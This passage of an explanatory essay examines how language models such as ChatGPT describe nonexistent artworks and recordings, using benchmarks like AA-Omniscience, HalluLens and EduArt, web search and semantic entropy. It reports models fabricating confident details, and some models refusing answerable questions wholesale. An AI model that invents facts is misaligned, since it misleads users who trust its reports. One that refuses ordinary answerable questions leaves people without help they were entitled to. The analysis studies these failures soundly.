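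Coverage also depends on the reader. If the catalogue covers 98% of works but the reader has only a 90% chance of recognizing an entry under a different title, the effective coverage is about 88%. The chance that a work exists when the reader finds no entry for it then rises from 0.8% to 4.8%.

Consulting a second record helps if its compilers did their own research. Two independent records that each cover half of an artist's work would together miss a quarter of it, which lowers the 18% to about 10%. If one copied the other, the figure would stay at 18%.

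Gould's Columbia discography is probably complete, so it is enough to dismiss the 1967 album. The list of his radio broadcasts is less complete, and several entries do not say what he played. If ChatGPT claimed that he had once played the G minor Ballade on a lost home tape, a reader could not disprove it from these records, but would have no evidence for it either.

### The lost Vermeers

Some paintings are on record but nobody can find them. On 16 May 1696, an auction in Amsterdam included 21 Vermeers, most or all of them from the estate of Jacob Dissius, a Delft printer. Essential Vermeer's *Advertisement of Vermeer paintings in the Dissius Amsterdam sale of 1696* reproduces the list, with a short description and price for each lot. Scholars have matched about 15 lots with surviving pictures. Three descriptions of heads are too vague to match with confidence. Three more lots fit no known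 painting: a portrait of Vermeer in a room, a gentleman washing his hands, and one of two views of houses.

Essential Vermeer rejects the idea that the portrait is *The Art of Painting*, which shows an artist at his easel, because the portrait sold for too little to have been such a large and magnificent picture. The artist also has his back to the viewer, which would be odd for a portrait.

If a user asks ChatGPT about Vermeer's *Gentleman Washing His Hands*, a reply that the painting never existed would almost certainly be wrong. According to a sale list, it showed the man in a room with a view through to another space, and it sold for 95 guilders, more than all but three of the other Vermeers in the sale. The list also mentions *beelden*, which some translators render as "figures" and others as "statues". ChatGPT could truthfully report all this and add that nobody knows where the picture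 is now, but it would be inventing any colour it gave for the man's coat.

None of the 21 descriptions mentions a merchant or a glass. The closest in subject among the lost paintings in other records is perhaps one of a woman eating oysters and pouring out wine.

In 1661 the Delft innkeeper Cornelis de Helt owned a Vermeer about which we know only that it had a black frame, so we can't rule out that it showed a glass merchant. But the date in ChatGPT's description, c. 1662–64, is slightly too late for a painting de Helt already owned in 1661, and no one could have learned about a blue sleeve from a note about a frame. Vermeer may have painted subjects that no surviving document describes, but ChatGPT would have no more information about them than anyone else.

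### Whether experts always notice

Some readers can reject a fabrication without looking anything up. When Davis asked ChatGPT for real references on art and artificial intelligence, it credited his colleague Kate Brown with an article she had not written. Brown would have known this at once, but few people know a subject as well as they know their own publications. Davis thought Foster's title sounded like something he might have read in *October*, and he had to search for it.

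ArtRKL's *Inside Vermeer's Illustrious Career and Few Surviving Works* describes how the forger Han van Meegeren deceived Vermeer scholars and museums for years. In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius declared van Meegeren's *Supper at Emmaus* a masterpiece by Vermeer, and a Rotterdam museum bought it. Van Meegeren confessed in 1945. Bredius knew the documents well, and his own research had linked the 1696 sale to Dissius. But scholars knew of few religious paintings by Vermeer and hoped to find more, which made them receptive to this one. Bredius was judging a physical object, but a text about a lost religious Vermeer could appeal to a specialist for the same reason.

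Some studies of expert readers test whether they can tell that a machine wrote a text, rather than whether they notice that the text is false. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put the same ten questions to Dennett and the model, then mixed each of his answers with four from the model. Experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer about 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well. An expert who chose the wrong answer had not necessarily accepted a falsehood, because the model could have stated Dennett's view correctly.

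In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir and colleagues did examine false content, and found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. In a small user study, programmers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They tended to catch the obvious ones but miss those they could have found only by running the code or consulting the documentation. Both studies used early models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

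Expertise in one subject may not help much in another. In *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues tested people on difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Similarly qualified people from other fields got 34%, even with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing would give 25%. The researchers had looked for questions that outsiders would find hard, and the test didn't involve judging essays, so the gap may be smaller for art history. Still, a Vermeer scholar may find a description of Gould's Chopin album as believable as anyone else would, unless she thinks to ask for the catalogue number.

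## How often current models do this, and what reduces it

The closest evidence comes from three benchmarks, none of which tests current models on artworks that don't exist. AA-Omniscience uses hard questions about real things, HalluLens uses invented names of other kinds, and EduArt uses exam questions about real art. They therefore give no figure for how often the ChatGPT of late 2026 would describe an invented work such as *The Glass Merchant*.

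### Hard questions without web search

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, runs a test called *AA-Omniscience*. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Each question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. The models have no web search or other tools, and are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted.

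The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model that always abstained would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the November 2025 paper. Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*, which covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

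The table gives results for five models, all without web search. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones. The October 2026 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026).

| Model | Test | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | November 2025 | 39% | ≈49% | 81% | ≈−10 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | ≈39% | 64% | ≈0 |
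| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | ≈31% | ≈49% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | October 2026 | 68% | ≈22% | ≈69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October 2026 | ≈59% | ≈5% | 11% | 54 |

If *c* is Gemini 4 Carbon's share of correct answers, then 0.54 = *c* − 0.11 × (1 − *c*), so *c* is about 0.59.

The two newest models have similar net scores but behave very differently when they don't know the answer. In those cases, Claude Fable 5.1 gives a wrong answer about two times in three, and Gemini 4 Carbon about one time in nine. This hallucination rate is a better guide than the net score to what happens when someone asks about *The Glass Merchant*, since the model never has the facts requested. It is still a rough guide, because every benchmark question has a true answer and most users do not tell a chatbot to answer only if it is confident.

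The highest net score rose from 13 in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, to 54 in October 2026. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the increase probably understates the improvement.

A model can also get a low hallucination rate by answering few questions. The lowest rate in October 2026 was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. That model's net score was outside the top three, so it cannot have answered more than about half the questions correctly. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, which does not match Argon's figure. It also reports that Google is offering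 Carbon to cybersecurity defenders first, so most people who ask about paintings will be using another model.

The evidence on OpenAI's models is thinner. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, an article from spring 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than its peers on this benchmark, but also gave wrong answers more often and abstained less often. GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44, in the edition before the October revision, but a net score alone does not show how often a model abstains.

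Newer models do not always abstain from answering more often than the ones they replace. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. On factual questions without outside sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs, which would include describing a missing image. It lists no separate test of questions with false premises.

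### Invented species and bookshops

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models about things that do not exist, but the models all date from 2024. They included GPT-4o, which ran ChatGPT at the time.

The researchers used two sets of invented names. For the first, they made 8,000 names, such as the animal *Penapis lusitanica*, by mixing words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then checked them against databases of real names. The second set had 1,950 businesses, events and product brands, including a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. Two language models proposed each group of names and a third combined them, because models often recognize their own inventions as fictitious. The researchers then checked the results with a web search.

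Each question assumed that its subject existed, as in "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?" The models answered without web search. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged whether each reply treated the subject as real, and it agreed with human judgments about 95% of the time. The last column of the table comes from a separate test with 5,000 short questions that can be answered from Wikipedia.

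| Model | Accepted invented species and medicines | Accepted invented businesses, events and brands | Refused answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.7% | 7.3% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9% | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% |

All 13 models accepted the mixed names more often than the invented businesses, events and brands. A mixed name can join two real words that do not belong together, so this result fits the idea that a false combination of familiar parts, such as Gould and the Ballades, is harder to detect than an unfamiliar name. But the two sets also differ in subject, and the models' training data may have included too few species names for them to distinguish real ones from invented ones.

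Claude's replies often expressed doubt but still accepted the name, and the strict scoring counted these as acceptances. In one, Claude placed an invented flowering plant in Mexico and added that this was all it could state with confidence. That reply would mislead a reader less than a full botanical description would.

### What models know about real art

A model that has learned more about Vermeer is more likely to recognize that a title is not one of his. In *EduArt*, Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2026) tested 12 models' knowledge of art history with 871 human-written questions from Italian school exercises on Renaissance painting and an American high-school art history exam. About half the questions included an image.

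On multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, five models scored between 94% and 97%, including GPT-5.5 at 95.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.7%. Scores were much lower on some of the other six formats. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6% on multiple choice but filled in 23.9% of the blanks correctly without a word list. Averaged over all seven formats, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 82.8%, GPT-5.5 80.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 67.3%.

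In the hardest format, the model had to find the wrong words in a passage about art. The score combines the share of wrong words the model found with the share of its flagged words that were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 6.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 78.8%. Asking a chatbot to proofread its own essay on a painting is a similar task, so the result depends heavily on the model. However, the passages were in Italian, and on multiple-choice questions, where the researchers could isolate the effect of language, the models did worse in Italian than in English.

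These scores do not measure whether a model would abstain, because the instructions required every model to answer and, if uncertain, to make an educated guess from the work's style and subject. A model could score 95% and still invent answers to the remaining 5% of questions. The questions were also about real art, so they did not test whether a model would reject a question about a work that does not exist.

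Requiring the models to justify their answers in two to four sentences did not reliably help either. The three Claude models improved slightly, but all the GPT and Gemini models did worse. Extra training in a subject can even make a model less likely to abstain. Jung and Gonen found that a model with additional legal training described invented legal terms in about 90% of its answers, compared with 64% for a general model.

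### Searching the web

Web search changes the text from which the model predicts its answer. The software sends a query to a search engine and adds some of the results to the model's input. Each token then depends on those results as well as on the question:

P(answer | question) becomes P(answer | question, search results)

If search results list Vermeer's paintings and none is called *The Glass Merchant*, the model is much more likely to say that the painting doesn't exist, but it may still use the results incorrectly.

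The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test from early 2026 with 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. The test counts an answer as wrong if the source it cites does not exist or does not support the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. Web search lowered GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate from 53.8% to 38.2%.

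Search was better at preventing references to nonexistent sources than at preventing unsupported content. On the research questions, the share of Claude's references that failed the existence check fell from 38.6% to 7%, while the share with unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. An answer about *The Glass Merchant* could still link to a real page on the 1696 Amsterdam sale and wrongly claim that the painting was one of the lots, and a reader who checked only that the link worked would miss the error.

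Google's AI Overviews, the short answers above its search results, have a similar problem. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports on 4,326 searches that the company Oumi examined for *The New York Times*. Accuracy rose from 85% in October to 91% in February, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Oumi used its own AI system to check the answers, and Google said the study had "serious holes".

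In one of the errors, Google's system found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but still answered that there was no record of his induction. A system could similarly deny that a real recording exists, even when its search has found the right discography.

The search may find nothing useful about an obscure but real work. A pianist's privately issued album, for example, might appear only in a printed catalogue or on a page in a language other than the query's. Jung and Gonen warn that searches outside English may return too few matches for things that do exist, so the model may abstain unnecessarily. They add that a rare term can return a few matches without giving the model enough to answer well, and that privacy or security concerns prevent some organizations from allowing searches.

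Search results can also be fabrications. 404 Media's *Google Serves AI Slop as Top Result* reports that a search for the painter Hieronymus Bosch returned an AI-generated version of *The Garden of Earthly Delights*, taken from a blog of AI-generated material, as its first and largest image, ahead of images of the real painting. This was an ordinary image search, but a chatbot that searches the web can receive the same material. If it described the picture, it would attribute to Bosch details that he never painted.

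Text can enter search results in the same way. If someone posts ChatGPT's essay on *The Glass Merchant* to a blog, a later search for the title will find it. Suppose a title has a 30% chance of being real before the search, and 90% of real works have a page about them. If no invented works had pages, finding one would prove the work real. If 10% of them did, finding a page would raise the chance that the work is real to only about 79%. A museum's own catalogue is better evidence than a general web search because the museum controls what goes into it.

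### Training a model to abstain

Even without search, developers can reduce fabrication by training a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong, as Meta did for Llama 3. In HalluLens, the largest Llama 3.1 model accepted the fewest invented names as real, but it refused 56.8% of the questions answerable from Wikipedia. GPT-4o refused only 4.1% of those questions and accepted far more invented names.

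A model that refuses less often can give more correct answers but also more wrong ones. Llama 3.1 70B refused 52.0% of the answerable questions, while Llama 3.3 70B refused only 20.0%. The newer model answered 39.8% of them correctly, up from 30.1%, but its wrong answers rose from about 18% to about 40%. That is roughly two more wrong answers for each additional correct one. It also accepted invented names more often, at an average rate of 40.8%, up from 24.0%. The models may differ in other ways, but the figures suggest that most of the older model's extra refusals avoided an error.

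Bang and colleagues nevertheless call all of these refusals false, because they assume the models learned the answers from Wikipedia in training. This is too harsh when a model saw a fact once and could not recall it, since "I don't know" is then an accurate reply, even if a better model would have answered correctly.

A refusal is clearly excessive when the model could have answered correctly. The Gemma models refused to discuss medicines whether or not they existed, so their refusals to discuss invented ones are not evidence that they could tell the difference. A chatbot trained to decline every question about an unfamiliar painting would be similarly unhelpful. This would mainly affect little-known artists, since the Llama and Claude models in HalluLens refused more often when asked about the subjects least prominent on Wikipedia.

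### Asking first whether the work exists

A user can first ask "Did Vermeer paint a picture called *The Glass Merchant*?" and request a description only if the answer is yes. Unlike a request for a description, this question doesn't assume that the painting exists. It works best before the model has described anything, because a description already in the conversation makes a "yes" more likely.

When a user asks whether an artwork exists, a "yes" is stronger evidence if the model rarely answers "yes" for invented works. Suppose the user thinks the work is equally likely to be real or invented, and the model answers "yes" for 95% of real works. If it also answers "yes" for 29% of invented works, about the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to reject PhantomBench's invented names, a "yes" raises the chance that the work is real from 50% to about 77%. If it does so for only 5% of invented works,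 close to the rate for GPT-OSS 20B at its low reasoning setting, the chance rises to 95%.

A "no" can mislead as well, especially about obscure works. Suppose the model recognizes only 40% of the real works by minor artists and still says yes to 29% of invented ones. After a "no", the chance that the work is real is

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.71) ≈ 0.46

or 46%, hardly lower than the 50% the user started with. For a famous artist whose works the model recognizes 95% of the time, the same "no" would lower the chance to about 7%. The question is therefore more useful for Vermeer than for a pianist who made a few private recordings.

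### Comparing repeated answers

Another way to detect fabrication is to ask the same question several times. A model that has learned where a painting hangs should keep naming the same place, while one that hasn't may name several. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a measure of this disagreement, called *semantic entropy*. It compares the meanings of the answers, so "in Berlin" and "Berlin is its home" count as the same answer.

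In a simple version, a program collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. The result is in *nats*, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm.

Suppose a model answers ten times that *The Glass Merchant* is in a certain place. It names a private collection in The Hague four times, the Rijksmuseum three times, a museum in Vienna twice and one in London once. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so

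H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28 nats

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. A developer could set a limit of, say, 0.5 nats and have the chatbot abstain above it. Nine matching answers and one different one give about 0.33, so the chatbot would still answer.

The method takes more computation than a single answer because the model has to write ten. It can also raise a false alarm if the program treats "the Gemäldegalerie" and "a museum in Berlin" as conflicting answers. Kalai and colleagues tested a similar check that takes less computation because it uses only two answers.

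Measuring the entropy of repeated answers does not detect a fabrication that the model gives consistently. Asked what *The Glass Merchant*, an invented Vermeer, is painted on, a model might answer "canvas" 97% of the time, because nearly all of Vermeer's pictures are on canvas. Ten answers would then all be "canvas" about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰), and when they were, their entropy would be 0. Low entropy shows that the model's answers are stable, but a strong association with Vermeer can make them stable as easily as a learned fact about a particular picture can.

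The program would have to test each claim in an essay separately. It would probably catch an invented inventory number and perhaps the collection in The Hague. It would be more likely to miss the canvas, the ultramarine and the window at the left, which are typical of Vermeer. A chatbot that deleted only the unstable claims could be left with a shorter description of *The Glass Merchant* made up entirely of such details.
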